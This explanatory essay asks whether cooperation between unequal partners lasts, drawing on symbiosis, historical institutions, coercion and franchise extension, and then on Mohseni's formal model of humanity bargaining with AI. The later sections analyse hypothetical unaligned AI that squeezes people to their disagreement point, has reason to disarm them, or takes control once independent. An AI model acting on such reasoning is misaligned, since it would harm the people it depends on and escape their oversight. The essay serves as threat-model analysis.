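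Mitochondria release energy, and in most complex cells they also help to make iron–sulphur clusters, small components that many proteins need. *Monocercomonoides* has lost its mitochondria, ending a partnership that had lasted more than a billion years. One of its ancestors picked up bacterial genes for making the clusters without mitochondria. A close relative has both these genes and a reduced form of mitochondrion, so *Fe–S cluster assembly in the supergroup Excavata* infers that the ancestor probably acquired the genes before the mitochondria were lost.

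Where mitochondria remain, they depend on the host cell. Gruber's *What's in a name?* (2019) describes how most of the proteins that work inside them come from genes in the host's nucleus. Mitochondria pass to daughter cells when the host cell divides. Gruber also reports the biologist Eva Nowack's suggestion that hosts began sending proteins into their symbionts early in the relationship, and that this first gave the host control. In her account, symbionts could then lose genes of their own and become unable to live without the proteins the host supplied.

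Mitochondria have done well out of their union with host cells if success is measured by numbers, since they are vastly numerous and almost every complex organism carries them. Chickens have done well by the same measure. Mohseni notes that domestication is also a mutualism in which one partner gains great influence over the other's reproduction. Mitochondria show that unequal partners can stay together, but their example leaves open whether the weaker partner keeps any control over its own future.

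### Programs that stopped stealing

In the simulation by Jha and colleagues, stealing became rare even among programs that had no memory and met at random, but thieves did not die out. The experimenters varied the share of stolen energy that a thief kept from 25% to 95%, and thieves remained roughly a fifth of the population. The energy wasted in stealing therefore cannot be the only reason there were so few thieves.

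A simpler model suggests that the timing of reproduction affects whether cooperation evolves. When reproduction depended on how much energy two programs had after interacting, thieves took over, even though mutual theft drained energy. When it depended on how much energy they had before interacting, theft gave no immediate advantage and cooperators took over. Jha and colleagues then let the timing evolve along with the behaviour. Cooperators won if mutual theft drained energy or left it unchanged, and kept a substantial share of the population even if mutual theft increased it.

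The most encouraging result for the optimists comes from a test in which paired programs could each solve a private sum or a shared one. If both solved their private sums correctly, each earned 5 times the regular energy ration. If both solved the shared sum, each earned 6 times the ration. If they chose differently, the private solver earned 7 times the ration and the other earned 2. A program therefore did better with the private sum whatever its partner did, yet populations moved towards the shared sum when free energy was scarce. They solved it more often when programs met only their neighbours.

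Changing the order of two events was enough to let thieves take over the population, so these findings do not show that cooperation evolves wherever there are gains to share. Jha and colleagues also left out theft that wastes nothing, and every program could freely read and overwrite its partner's code. In one recorded encounter, a "cooperative" program used its greater speed to stop a thief halfway through and replace the thief's code with its own. That protects the population against theft, but the slower partner does not survive.

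### A trend, or the unions that survived?

The case for a trend is strongest when the organisms that unite are related. Biologists count 13 to 25 separate origins of multicellular life, depending on the definition. That is too many to be a single stroke of luck, and West and colleagues find the same few conditions behind these origins.

But those conditions are narrow. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* (Carmel, Shavit and colleagues, 2023) describes complexity as rising in certain lineages, with long periods of slow change between leaps.

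Parasites also show that prolonged contact does not necessarily produce cooperation. A tapeworm can live in the same host for years, and the relationship remains one-sided. Exploitation continues even after once-separate units have combined into one organism. Some genes spread by copying themselves around the genome at the expense of the rest. In plants, genes outside the nucleus can stop the plant from producing pollen, which helps those genes because they are usually inherited through seeds.

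The failures are also hard to count. Bourke points out that we can't observe lineages that internal conflict drove to extinction. Nobody knows the real odds that a new partnership will last, but suppose that 1,000 form, 990 separate, turn parasitic or die out, and ten fuse permanently. A biologist who arrives a hundred million years later will find the ten and few traces of the others. Those ten would look like evidence of a tendency to unite, even though only one in a hundred partnerships fused.

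Cooperation can also grow because some unions last. Once the members of a union cannot reproduce alone, they rarely separate, so these unions accumulate and can become parts of larger ones. The size of the largest union can therefore increase over time even if most partnerships fail. This is the trend the biological record supports, but it gives no reason to expect that two particular parties meeting for the first time will end up cooperating. It is weakest for unlike partners, whose lasting unions mostly depended on shared reproduction or on one side's control.

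Human societies do not fit the pattern of the major transitions well. Some researchers argue that humans have undergone such a transition or are undergoing one now. Townsend, Ferraro and colleagues (2023) disagree in *Human cooperation and evolutionary transitions in individuality*. They argue that private property and inequality brought back the competition that earlier, more equal bands had suppressed. People still compete within their groups and can leave to raise children elsewhere. Yet they have come to cooperate in groups of millions, most of whose members are neither close relatives nor bound to reproduce together.

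## How cooperation grew in human societies

Twelve thousand years ago, the largest political units held a few hundred people. The largest now hold more than a billion. *Human societal development* (Carmel, 2023) puts the increase at seven orders of magnitude. According to *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions*, societies became more complex more often than they became simpler, but some went through several cycles of expansion and collapse.

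The first step of the argument from history, that cooperation has spread to larger groups, is therefore fairly well supported for humans. The second step, that it spread because it benefited those who cooperated, is harder to establish, since large societies can form through conquest as well as trade.

### How merchants came to trust strangers

In the eleventh century, Jewish merchants known as the Maghribi traders shipped goods around the Mediterranean and relied on agents in distant ports to sell them. An agent could keep the money and report that the goods had spoiled. *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade* (Greif, 1993) argues that the traders dealt with this problem by forming a coalition whose members hired one another as agents, spread news of cheating by letter, and refused to hire anyone who had cheated a fellow member.

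Suppose an agent earns 10 a year in this trade, could earn 4 a year in other work, and has one chance to steal 30. If the merchant he robs dismisses him but another hires him a year later, he loses 6 in wages and gains 24 overall. If every merchant refuses to hire him, he loses 6 a year for the rest of his working life, so he earns more by staying honest if he expects to work for more than five more years.

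Greif argues that even merchants whom the agent never robbed would join the boycott, because hiring a known cheat costs more. The cheat has little future employment to lose, so a merchant would have to pay him more than an agent with a clean record to keep him honest.

Edwards and Ogilvie, in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, reject this account. They find no example in the documents of a coalition at work, and they say the traders used the courts to enforce agreements with agents. They accept that some of the traders formed a web of trusted associates. Greif replied in *The Maghribi traders* (2012) that he had always said the traders used courts for various purposes. By his count, the documents reflect thousands of relations between merchants and agents, but fewer than six court documents might concern a dispute between a merchant and an agent. This makes it unlikely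 that lawsuits were routine, but the possibility of a lawsuit could still have kept agents honest, since an effective threat would leave few records.

Letters can spread news within a small community, but not among thousands of strangers. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) showed how a judge with no power to use force could provide this information instead. Its example was the fairs of Champagne, the centre of European trade for much of the thirteenth century. In the model, a trader pays the judge a small fee before each deal to ask whether the other trader has an unpaid judgment against him. If the trader who asked is then cheated, he can complain, and the judge can award damages. If the cheat doesn't pay, the judge records it, and later partners who ask will refuse to deal honestly with him. A trader who owes 8 in damages will therefore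 pay if losing honest trade would cost him more than 8. Traders also have a reason to pay the fee, because those who don't ask can't complain.

The model is sound, but it may not describe the Champagne fairs. Edwards and Ogilvie (2012) found that public authorities, not private judges, enforced contracts there. Ogilvie adds in *Medieval Champagne Fairs* that the fairs flourished while rulers offered these services to everyone, and that business moved elsewhere when rulers reserved them for privileged groups. If she is right, a foreign merchant relied for his safety on a ruler strong enough to rob him, and was protected from that ruler by being able to take his business to another town.

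Markets may also change how people treat strangers. *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (Henrich et al., 2010) reports experiments in 15 populations, from Hadza foragers in Tanzania to a town in Missouri. In one game, a player received about a day's local wage and decided how much to give to an anonymous person from the same community, who could do nothing in return. Average gifts ranged from 26% to 47% of the money across populations. People gave more in populations that bought more of their food instead of growing, hunting or gathering it. Predicted gifts were about 23 percentage points larger in a population that bought all its food and followed a world religion than in one that bought none and followed a local religion.

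This result suggests that trade can accompany fairness even towards someone who has no leverage. But Henrich and colleagues did not assign populations to markets at random, and people who already treated strangers fairly may have found it easier to start trading. The players were also dividing a windfall, which is a much smaller temptation than another group's land or labour.

### What made societies large

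In *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (2022), Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues tested rival explanations for the growth of societies. They used data on 373 societies in 35 regions between 9600 BCE and 1900 CE from Seshat, a databank of world history. They measured each society's scale by combining its population, its territory and the size of its largest settlement. They then tried more than 100,000 combinations of 17 possible causes to find which conditions in one century best predicted scale in the next.

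Farming and war best predicted the growth of societies. Societies became larger where farming was productive and long established, and where people had more advanced weapons and armour. The strongest single predictor was the spread of iron and cavalry. Marketplaces, money, irrigation and public works were also tested but were not included in the best models.

In Turchin and colleagues' equation, the arrival of both iron and cavalry makes a society about twice as large a century later as it would otherwise have been (an increase of 0.32 on a scale where one unit is a tenfold difference in size), and the effect builds up over later centuries. In each major region of Eurasia, empires larger than any before them appeared three or four centuries after cavalry did. The largest covered about 3 million square kilometres, and this remained the limit for nearly two thousand years, until gunpowder.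 Hawaii went through a similar change much faster. Four or more chiefdoms ruled the islands when Captain Cook arrived in 1778, and soon afterwards one chief used Western weapons to conquer the rest.

Theories that stress war hold that it eliminates societies whose members work together badly. People inside the surviving societies may cooperate very well, but their way of cooperating spreads because their neighbours lose, which is a different process from two farmers learning to help each other. When an empire absorbs a village, that also counts as growth in scale, whether the villagers welcomed the empire or fought it. This is compatible with Wright's thesis, which gives zero-sum rivalry a part in building larger groups, but it fits badly with the simpler claim that cooperation spread because everybody gained. If AI agents followed the same path, competition between companies or states would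 produce larger and better coordinated teams of agents, and outsiders would have no particular reason to expect good treatment from them.

Turchin and colleagues' data may understate the effect of trade. They recorded only whether a society had marketplaces, not how much its people traded, though they measured military technology in much more detail. They also measured the size of states, which leaves out cooperation between merchants across borders. They want better data on Africa and the Americas. They think markets and money probably help hold large societies together once those societies exist.

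There is also good evidence that some early governments began as a service to the people they governed. *The Economic Origins of Government* (Allen, Bertazzini and Heldring, 2023) studied places in southern Iraq where a river changed course. Farmers who had watered their fields straight from the river now needed shared canals. States formed in these places, built canals and collected tribute. If states had begun as a form of plunder, they should have been less likely to appear there, because the dry land left less to take. This natural experiment is stronger evidence about cause than a correlation across centuries, though it concerns small early states in one region. Governments could have begun by organising canals and later grown by conquest.

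Larger societies shared their gains unevenly. *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution* reports that large groups, political hierarchy and great wealth inequality often appeared together.

### Whether violence has declined

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that violence of almost every kind has declined, partly because governments suppress feuds and partly because trade gives people a stake in each other's survival. For wars, this conclusion depends heavily on the method of counting. Pinker adjusts deaths for the world's population at the time, and Cirillo and Taleb's *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) gives figures that show how much this adjustment matters.

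| War | Deaths (middle estimate) | Share of world population | Same share of the 2015 population |
|---|---|---|---|
| An Lushan rebellion, China, 755–763 | 13 million | 5.4% | 389 million |
| Second World War, 1939–1945 | 73 million | 3.2% | 228 million |

The Second World War killed more than five times as many people as the An Lushan rebellion, but a person alive in 755, when the rebellion began, was more likely to die in it than a person alive in 1939 was to die in the war. The old figures are also unreliable. Cirillo and Taleb warn that the rebellion's true toll could be a tenth of the usual estimate.

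Their main objection is that the Long Peace, the period since 1945 without a war between the great powers, could easily be luck. They collected 565 conflicts since the year 1 that each killed more than 3,000 people. Wars that killed at least 5 million came 93 years apart on average. If such wars occur at random at that rate, the chance of sixty years without one is about 52%. With Pinker's adjustment for population, the average gap shrinks to 35 years and the chance falls to about 18%.

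Cirillo and Taleb say that the data neither support nor contradict a lasting change in the likelihood of war. Their figures do not affect Pinker's evidence on murder and cruel punishment, which does not concern rare, enormous wars. Cirillo (2020), in *Forecasting*, adds the sociologist Michael Mann's objection that the Long Peace covers only Western Europe and North America, and that countries such as the United States kept fighting elsewhere.

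In *Only the Dead* (2019), the political scientist Bear Braumoeller examined how readily states start conflicts and how deadly their wars become. He found no long-term decline in either, although states started fewer conflicts after the Cold War. He attributes much of the variation to international orders, which are groups of states that keep the peace among themselves but clash with rival groups. Peace can therefore grow within an order without the world as a whole becoming more peaceful.

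If living in large societies had taught people to care more about outsiders, it might show in how they treated wartime enemies. In *Social complexity is not strongly predictive of indiscriminate killing of wartime enemies*, Basava (2025) compared 73 societies and found little or no link between their size and centralisation and how selectively they killed enemies.

### When one side could take what it wanted

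In the eighteenth century, the Comanche controlled the southern Great Plains of North America and raided deep into Mexico and Texas. Spanish officials in New Mexico made peace with them in 1786 and traded with them. Turchin and colleagues recount that the United States overran the Comanche during the next century and had confined them to a reservation by 1875. This happened because the Comanche's neighbours had become strong enough to act without their consent, not because the Comanche had become worse trading partners.

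Conquerors often went on dealing with the people they defeated. In Peru, the Spanish expanded an Inca system of compulsory labour. From 1573 they required more than 200 communities to send a seventh of their adult men to the mines, and the system lasted for over two centuries. Repeated dealings gave these communities little protection, because the Spanish were likely to respond to a refusal by sending soldiers rather than offering better terms.

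Forced labour often leaves a country poorer than it could be, so rulers and subjects should both be able to gain from a deal to end it. Suppose a colony produces 100 under forced labour, and the ruler takes 60. With free labour it would produce 150. The subjects could pay the ruler 80 to set them free and still have 70 left, instead of 40. But if the ruler gives up his army, the subjects have no reason to keep paying him. If he keeps it, he can take the first payment and bring back forced labour.

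A commitment problem arises when a party cannot bind itself now to terms that it will later have the power and motive to break. This can prevent two sides from reaching an agreement even when both see that they would gain from it. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), explaining that year's economics prize, describes how rulers choose harmful institutions to extract resources, and how a commitment problem then keeps those institutions in place.

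Serfdom and slavery raise a further difficulty, because landowners badly needed the people they exploited. In *The Causes of Slavery*, Domar (1969) suggested that landowners used coercion partly because of this need. Suppose a worker adds 10 sacks of grain to an estate's harvest and needs 4 to live. Where land is plentiful and workers are scarce, competing landowners will bid his pay up towards 10. A landowner who can stop him from leaving can pay him 4 and keep 6. Where land is scarce and workers are plentiful, one more worker may add only 4 sacks. Free workers then earn little more than they need to live, so a landowner gains almost nothing by coercing them.

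Domar took the idea from Russian history. From the late fifteenth century the state fought long wars that taxes could not pay for, so it gave land to its fighting men, who lived off the labour of the peasants there. The peasants gradually lost the right to leave. Scarcity alone would not have produced this result, because the landowners also needed a government that took their side.

Serfdom weakened in Western Europe after the Black Death made workers scarce in the fourteenth century, which seems to contradict Domar. The historian Michael Postan and the economists Douglass North and Robert Thomas raised this objection, which VoxEU's *Labour scarcity and labour coercion* discusses. Scarcity can make a captive worker more valuable, but it can also make it easier for a runaway to find another lord or a town willing to take him.

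Klein and Ogilvie, in *Was Domar Right?*, tested which effect was stronger in 11,349 serf villages in Bohemia in 1757. On balance, villages with more land per worker had more coercion, as Domar expected. The effect was much larger when they counted animal as well as human labour, and it weakened as land became more plentiful. The evidence covers one society in one year, and Bohemian lords had political support that many Western lords lacked.

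These cases weaken the hope of Brynjolfsson and others that people will keep their bargaining power with AI if they remain indispensable. An indispensable worker can demand a lot if he is free to leave, but his employer also gains a lot by preventing him from leaving.

Some economic historians have described serfdom in Western Europe as a contract in which peasants exchanged labour for protection. But much of the danger came from other lords, so a serf could be better off with his lord than without him and still be worse off than if there had been no lords.

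### Why elites shared the vote

Some groups with little power won lasting concessions. During the nineteenth century, most Western societies extended the vote to poorer men, who could then vote to tax the rich. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that elites did this to prevent revolution, and that only the vote made their promises of redistribution believable.

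A simplified version of their model shows why. Suppose the elite can transfer at most 10 a year to the poor, a revolution is worth a total of 60 to the poor, and both sides value next year at 90% of this year. The poor can threaten revolution only in some years, perhaps after a lost war or during a slump. In other years the elite has no reason to pay. If q is the chance of a threat in any later year, an elite that keeps power can offer the poor 10 now and later payments worth 90q. If a threat arises in one year out of ten, the offer is worth only 19, so the poor do better to revolt. The vote lets them collect 10 every year, which is worth 100, so they accept it.

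If the threat is present in eight years out of ten, the elite's offer is worth 82, which is more than a revolution is worth, so the elite can pay and keep its power. A frequent threat can therefore produce payments without democracy, while a rare one forces the elite to give up control. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may explain why Germany, which had the strongest socialist party in Europe, got a welfare state in the nineteenth century but full democracy only in 1919. They later corrected the formal result, as *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) discusses, so these thresholds are best taken as an illustration.

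British history fits the argument reasonably well. Riots in 1830 preceded the Reform Act of 1832, which still left about 23 million people without a vote. Parliament showed little interest in further reform during the 1850s. It extended the vote again in 1867, after an economic slump and riots in Hyde Park, and the electorate grew from 1.4 million to 2.5 million. Taxes rose from 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927. Fear of revolution also seems to have spread between countries. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* notes that Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands introduced democratic reforms after the revolutions of 1848 in France and Germany.

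Acemoglu and Robinson consider other explanations for why elites extended the vote. Politicians might have wanted new voters for their own party, but the British Conservatives passed the 1867 reform and lost the next election. Elites might have come to see exclusion as unjust, but Enlightenment ideas had spread across Europe long before Germany and Sweden became democracies. The timing of the reforms matches unrest more closely than the spread of these ideas.

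But the vote was a less secure commitment than the model assumes. France introduced universal male suffrage after the revolution of 1848, then took the vote away from 2.8 million men in 1850. Their legal right to vote protected them only while the government had reason to fear them or to respect the right for its own sake.

The threat of revolution does not explain women's suffrage well. British suffragettes bombed railway stations and cut telegraph lines, but Acemoglu and Robinson do not think this threatened a revolution, and they attribute the reform mostly to changed attitudes towards women. They add that votes for women did little to shift income from rich to poor. Moral change may happen more easily when the powerful have less to lose from it.

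### The abolition of slavery

Abolition is the best evidence that people with little power can gain without having much to offer, because it required sacrifice from the societies that ended slavery. But enslaved people did have some power. In 1791 they rose up in the French colony of Saint-Domingue. France abolished slavery in 1794, tried to restore it in 1802, and lost the colony, which became independent Haiti in 1804. In Jamaica, as many as 60,000 enslaved people joined a revolt at the end of 1831, and the British Parliament voted to abolish slavery less than two years later. About 180,000 Black soldiers, many of whom had escaped from slavery, fought for the Union in the American Civil War.

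A second explanation is that slavery became unprofitable. The historian Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain turned against slavery as its Caribbean colonies lost their economic importance. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave economy was still valuable and growing when Britain banned the slave trade in 1807. Economic interests still shaped the terms of abolition. Parliament paid £20 million in compensation to slave owners and nothing to the people they had enslaved.

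Moral conviction has to explain much of the cooperation that self-interest does not. Hundreds of thousands of Britons signed petitions against slavery, and many gave up sugar grown by enslaved people. After 1807 Britain used its navy and diplomacy to suppress other countries' slave trade. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape's *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999) estimates that this campaign cost nearly 2% of national income a year for sixty years, and that about 5,000 Britons died in it. Britain would have had little reason to spend so much for so long if it had been pursuing profit.

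The causes of abolition varied from place to place. In Haiti, resistance by enslaved people was decisive. Resistance explains less about Britain's 1807 ban on the slave trade, since no revolt threatened Britain itself, and moral conviction probably mattered most. By 1833, revolt in Jamaica and campaigning in Britain were both adding to the pressure for abolition, and historians can't easily separate their effects.

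The British campaign against the slave trade is evidence against the view that the strong never give up an advantage. But the Britons who gave up sugar cared about other people's welfare for its own sake and did not expect enslaved people to repay them, so the campaign does not support the claim that mutual gain produces good treatment. Abolition is therefore a reason to hope that an aligned AI would treat people well, but it is little evidence about an AI that cares nothing for them. Moral conviction was also slow to develop, since the Atlantic slave trade had been running for about three centuries when Britain banned it in 1807.

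In these cases, people did better because they could leave, like the merchants in Champagne, or because their rulers feared them, like poorer men in Britain. People who could do neither were usually exploited, unless somebody with power cared what happened to them. Repeated dealings and mutual need don't explain the difference. Andean communities dealt with the Spanish for generations, and Russian landowners could not have farmed without peasants, yet both the communities and the peasants did badly.

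## Rough equality of power

Philosophers have long suspected that fair dealing depends on a rough balance of power. Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), treated that balance as a fact of nature. He argued that even the weakest person can kill the strongest by plotting in secret or joining forces with others, and he thought people were even more equal in mind than in body. On this view, nobody is strong enough to be safe without peace, so everybody has a reason to want rules.

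David Hume considered what would happen without this balance by imagining rational creatures who lived among humans but were too weak ever to resist or make anyone feel their resentment. He concluded that humanity would oblige us to treat these creatures gently, but that justice would not restrain us, and they would own nothing except by our permission. This conclusion explains why Zagorac, in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, calls the passage controversial. Hume wrote that humans already stand in this position towards animals. He thought Europeans had been tempted to see Native Americans the same way, and had then thrown off the restraints of humanity as well as those of justice.

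The philosopher David Gauthier built a theory on this idea in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He argued that moral rules are constraints that self-interested people accept because each of them gains when all comply. He accepted that such a morality excludes beings with nothing to offer, such as animals or people born with severe disabilities. A much stronger party may also gain most from coercion, and the theory gives it no reason to hold back. Gauthier wanted bargainers to start from what each would have had in the other's absence (the no-interaction baseline), so that a threat to burn down a barn would gain nothing. But on his theory, only those who expect to gain from cooperation have a reason to respect that starting point.

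Martha Nussbaum's *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) instead bases justice on people's dignity and what they need for a decent life, so someone who will never contribute anything has the same claims as anyone else. This is a better account of what the strong owe the weak, since few people believe that a disabled child has no claims on anybody. But it motivates only those who already care about doing right. An AI that gave no weight to human welfare could understand Nussbaum's reasoning perfectly and still have no motive to act on it.

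Hobbes and Gauthier describe different forms of leverage. In Hobbes, people are equal because they can kill one another, while in Gauthier, bargainers need something to offer. Humans could lose either form of leverage while keeping the other.

### Cooperation between unequal partners

Cooperation can last without exactly equal power. In *Social dilemmas among unequals* (2019), Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues studied repeated games in which players decide how much money to put into a common pot, which grows and is shared among all the players. Players could start each round with different amounts, and one player's contributions could grow more than another's.

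Suppose A and B have 100 between them. Any money they put into a shared pot grows by 60% and is then split equally. If A has 60 and B has 40, and both put in everything, each takes home 80, so A gains 20 by cooperating. If A has 90 and B has 10, each again takes home 80, but A would do better to keep the 90, so B can't get A to cooperate by threatening never to contribute again.

If A's money instead grows by 90% in the pot and B's by only 30%, and A starts with 90 and B with 10, each takes home 92, so A gains a little by cooperating. Hauser and colleagues found more generally that extreme inequality prevents cooperation, but some inequality in wealth can support it if the richer player is also the more productive one. In their experiment with human players, total earnings were highest when the more productive players had more money, and cooperation quickly broke down when the less productive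 players had more.

This is mildly encouraging, because a rich AI would probably also be productive. But A and B had to split the pot equally, and the worst either could do was stop contributing. A much stronger party might also dictate the split or take the other's money.

### A model of bargaining with AI

Mohseni allows for both. He models humanity and AI as two parties dividing one unit of resources, which could represent land, energy and materials. The list below gives the quantities in the model, with values for a worked example.

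| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| x | share of the resources that humans get | the parties bargain over it |
| s | how productive resources are in human hands (1 before AI) | 5 |
| κ | AI capability: what the AI produces, for its own goal, from all the resources | 100 |
| θ | AI independence: the fraction of its productivity that the AI keeps without human help | varies |
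| δ | cost of conflict for humans: the fraction of their pre-AI payoff they lose if bargaining fails | 0.5 |
| γ | cost of conflict for the AI: the fraction of its full output it loses if bargaining fails | 0 at first |
| p | the AI's bargaining power, from 0 to 1 | varies |
| α | alignment, from 0 to 1 | 0 at first |

The human payoff is 1 − e^(−sx), where x is the share of resources people hold and s is how productive those resources are in human hands. Each extra bit of resources therefore helps people less than the one before. Before AI, people held all the resources (x = 1) and s was 1, so their no-interaction baseline is a payoff of about 0.63. If AI raises s to 5, people reach 0.63 again with only a fifth of the resources, because 5 × 0.2 = 1.

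The AI produces κ(1 − x) as long as people get at least 5% of the resources, the assumed minimum for keeping their labour, institutions and infrastructure going. If people get less, the AI produces only a fraction θ of that amount. Its payoff is a weighted average of its own output, with weight 1 − α, and the human payoff, with weight α.

The two sides settle on the share that maximises

(human gain)^(1−p) × (AI gain)^p,

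where each gain is measured from the disagreement point. A high p therefore tilts the split towards the AI. It stands for advantages such as patience, speed, and the ability to commit to a position.

The model treats all humans as one party and all AI systems as another, which is a large simplification. It doesn't require AI to have anything like human desires. If AI remains a tool, the second party is the people who control it, and α is how much they care about everyone else.

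### What an AI would pay for human help

An AI with no alignment gives people resources only to get something in return. With capability at 100, the most it will give them depends on how much it could produce alone.

| AI independence (θ) | AI output alone | AI output if humans get a fifth | Largest share the AI would give |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 80 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 80 | 80 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 90 | 80 | 10% |

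At θ = 0.5, human help is worth so much that the AI could give people a fifth of the resources and still come out 30 ahead. At 0.8, it would gain nothing by giving them that much. At 0.9, it would give them at most a tenth, and their payoff would be 0.39 instead of 0.63. Exchange can therefore benefit the AI while keeping people above their baseline only if θ is below 0.8. Mohseni's Proposition 1 gives the general limit as 1 minus the share people need, provided that this share is at least the minimum that keeps them working.

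The condition does not depend on the AI's capability, κ. An AI with κ at 10,000 would produce a hundred times as much in every column, but the largest share it would give would stay the same. Superior ability is therefore not enough to end a mutualism. On these assumptions, a brilliant AI that cannot run a power station is a better partner than a mediocre one that can. Comparative advantage, the principle that trade can benefit both sides even if one is better at everything, ensures only that human help adds something, and here it has to add more than a fifth.

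People might also get their share by threatening to do damage. Suppose θ is 0.9, and people could destroy 15 units of the AI's output if talks failed. The AI would then be left with 75, so it would accept giving people up to a quarter of the resources. The most it will give is 1 − θ + γ, the sum of its dependence on people (1 − θ, here 0.1) and what it would lose in a conflict (γ, here 0.15).

This second kind of leverage gives the AI a reason to disarm people, because it gets 80 if they take a fifth but would get 90 if they did not exist. The arrangement is closer to a truce than to a mutualism. The leverage also fades as the AI grows. If κ rises to 1,000 and people can still destroy only 15 units, γ falls from 15% to 1.5%, and the AI would give them no more than 11.5%. European elites who feared revolution faced a similar threat, but their capacity to withstand a revolution did not grow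 tenfold in a few years.

Mohseni assumes that as AI becomes more capable, its independence rises and γ falls. The assumption about γ is more doubtful. A more capable AI may have more to lose from an attack on a few data centres, if it still runs on them. People could also develop better ways to shut AI down, perhaps with the help of other AIs.

### Who gets the gains

That a good deal exists does not mean that people will get it. Suppose the AI can produce nothing at all without human help (θ = 0), and people would lose half of their pre-AI payoff if talks failed. The formula for the bargain then gives these results:

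| AI's bargaining power (p) | Share of resources humans get | Human payoff compared with before AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 36% | 132% |
| 0.9 | 15% | 85% |
| close to 1 | 8% | 50% |

With equal bargaining power, people end up a third better off than before AI. When the AI holds nearly all the power, they get only the larger of what they would have had if talks had failed and what is needed to keep them working (Proposition 2). In this example, both amounts are less than they had before AI, even though the AI depends on them completely. Domar's Russian landowners likewise depended on their peasants, who still ended up worse off.

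The last row is an extreme case. An AI that would lose everything in a breakdown should find it hard to sound indifferent to one, and it is not obvious why it would hold nearly all the power. But the outcome in the middle row is also bad. Mohseni also solved the model for 16,384 combinations of its parameters. In 62% of them, some division of resources would have left both sides better off than they would be without each other. With no alignment, bargaining led to such a division in only 37%. These figures depend on the parameter ranges he chose, so they are not probabilities, but they show that the two sides can often miss a deal that would benefit both.

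Competition between AIs could increase the human share. If several AIs bid for human help and only one can have it, they raise their offers until the winner gains nothing from the deal. At θ = 0.5, people would then get half the resources. Bidding can never get people more than their help is worth to the AIs, so this protection disappears as the AIs stop needing human help. AIs that are copies of one model, or that are run by one developer, might also bargain as a single party instead of competing.

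Competition between humans has the opposite effect. Suppose two regions can each supply a metal that the AI needs. Each had an income of 10 before AI and would have 6 if it sold the AI nothing, because the AI has made energy expensive. The metal is worth 50 to the AI. If one region asks for 9, the other can get the contract by asking for 8, and they keep undercutting each other until the AI pays only 6. Both regions are then worse off than they were before AI. They could ask for much more if they sold jointly, or if only one of them had a mine.

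Proposition 8 states this generally. If the AI can buy what it needs from any of several identical groups, each group ends up at its disagreement point, however badly the AI needs the product. A group has leverage when it controls something the AI cannot get elsewhere. Merchants at the Champagne fairs benefited from this rule because they could take their business elsewhere.

This matters for proposals to govern AI by controlling chips and data centres. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5% of the population controls something the AI depends on. Even with no alignment, this elite stays better off than before AI until θ passes 0.92. Everyone else needs an alignment of 0.81 to avoid being worse off when θ is only 0.5. The gap comes from his assumptions that the majority has less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict. If the majority matched the elite on both, it would also need no alignment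 when θ is 0.5. But the assumptions seem fair, since most people don't own chip factories. Their prospects would depend on how the chip owners chose to treat them, and an average across all humans would hide the difference between the two groups.

### How much an AI would have to care

Once an AI needs nothing from people and has nothing to fear from them, it will leave them a fifth of the resources only if it wants to. Suppose θ is 1 and the AI has all the bargaining power. When people have exactly a fifth, a little more raises their payoff at a rate of 5/e, or about 1.84 per unit of resources. It lowers the AI's output at a rate of κ. The AI will give more only if

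α × 1.84 > (1 − α) × κ,

so the alignment it needs is κ/(κ + 1.84). This is the second part of Proposition 3. The results depend on whether resources become more valuable to the AI as it becomes more capable.

| AI capability (κ) | Alignment needed if resources gain value to the AI as κ grows | Alignment needed if they do not |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.35 |
| 1,000 | 0.998 | 0.35 |

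Reducing the AI's bargaining power changes the middle column only slightly. No bargain can leave both sides better off than they would be without each other unless alignment is above 0.76 when capability is 10 and above 0.97 when capability is 100.

An alignment of 0.84 is the weight an AI puts on human welfare relative to the weight it puts on its own output. It does not mean that the AI shares 84% of human values, and it depends on the units used to measure output. Suppose an AI makes paperclips and its capability is 10. If we count the paperclips in boxes of ten, its capability becomes 1 and the alignment it needs drops from 0.84 to 0.35, although the AI and its behaviour are unchanged. Mohseni acknowledges this and relies only on the direction in which the required alignment moves. In any fixed units, the alignment needed approaches 1 if extra resources become more and more valuable to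 the AI relative to what they do for people.

He calls this the premise of insatiable goals, and his results depend heavily on it, as the last two columns show. In his runs, about 42% of the parameter combinations required an alignment of at least 0.9 when the AI's use for resources grew with its capability, and none did when that use stayed fixed.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts that most goals make seeking great power or resources worthwhile in practice. She would like some romance in her life, for example, and owning the universe might help, but taking it over would require so much effort that she finds the idea laughable. A chess player who cares only about winning a timed game should not spend that time gathering resources to improve their play. The same would be true of an AI whose goals end next week or need only modest resources.

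This argument is good for the typical goal but weaker for the most capable AIs. Grace accepts that taking over would probably be easier for an AI than for her, and asks how much easier, which presumably depends on how capable the AI is. A single powerful AI with open-ended goals is also enough to create competition for everything, and such AIs may spread if they keep more resources than the rest. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences*, a 2026 post, suggests giving AIs things they may want that are easy to provide, such as having their behaviour reinforced. But it warns that there would still be a high risk of such AIs taking control once they were vastly more powerful than humanity.

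### Would a stronger AI leave people alone?

An AI that did not need people might ignore them. Barnett argues in the discussion under his *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024) that as humans lose influence, harming them becomes easier but also less worthwhile. Hunter-gatherers almost never interfere with anyone's plans today, so hardly anyone has a reason to fight them. If they ran the world's major governments, people who hated their policies would have a reason to fight them.

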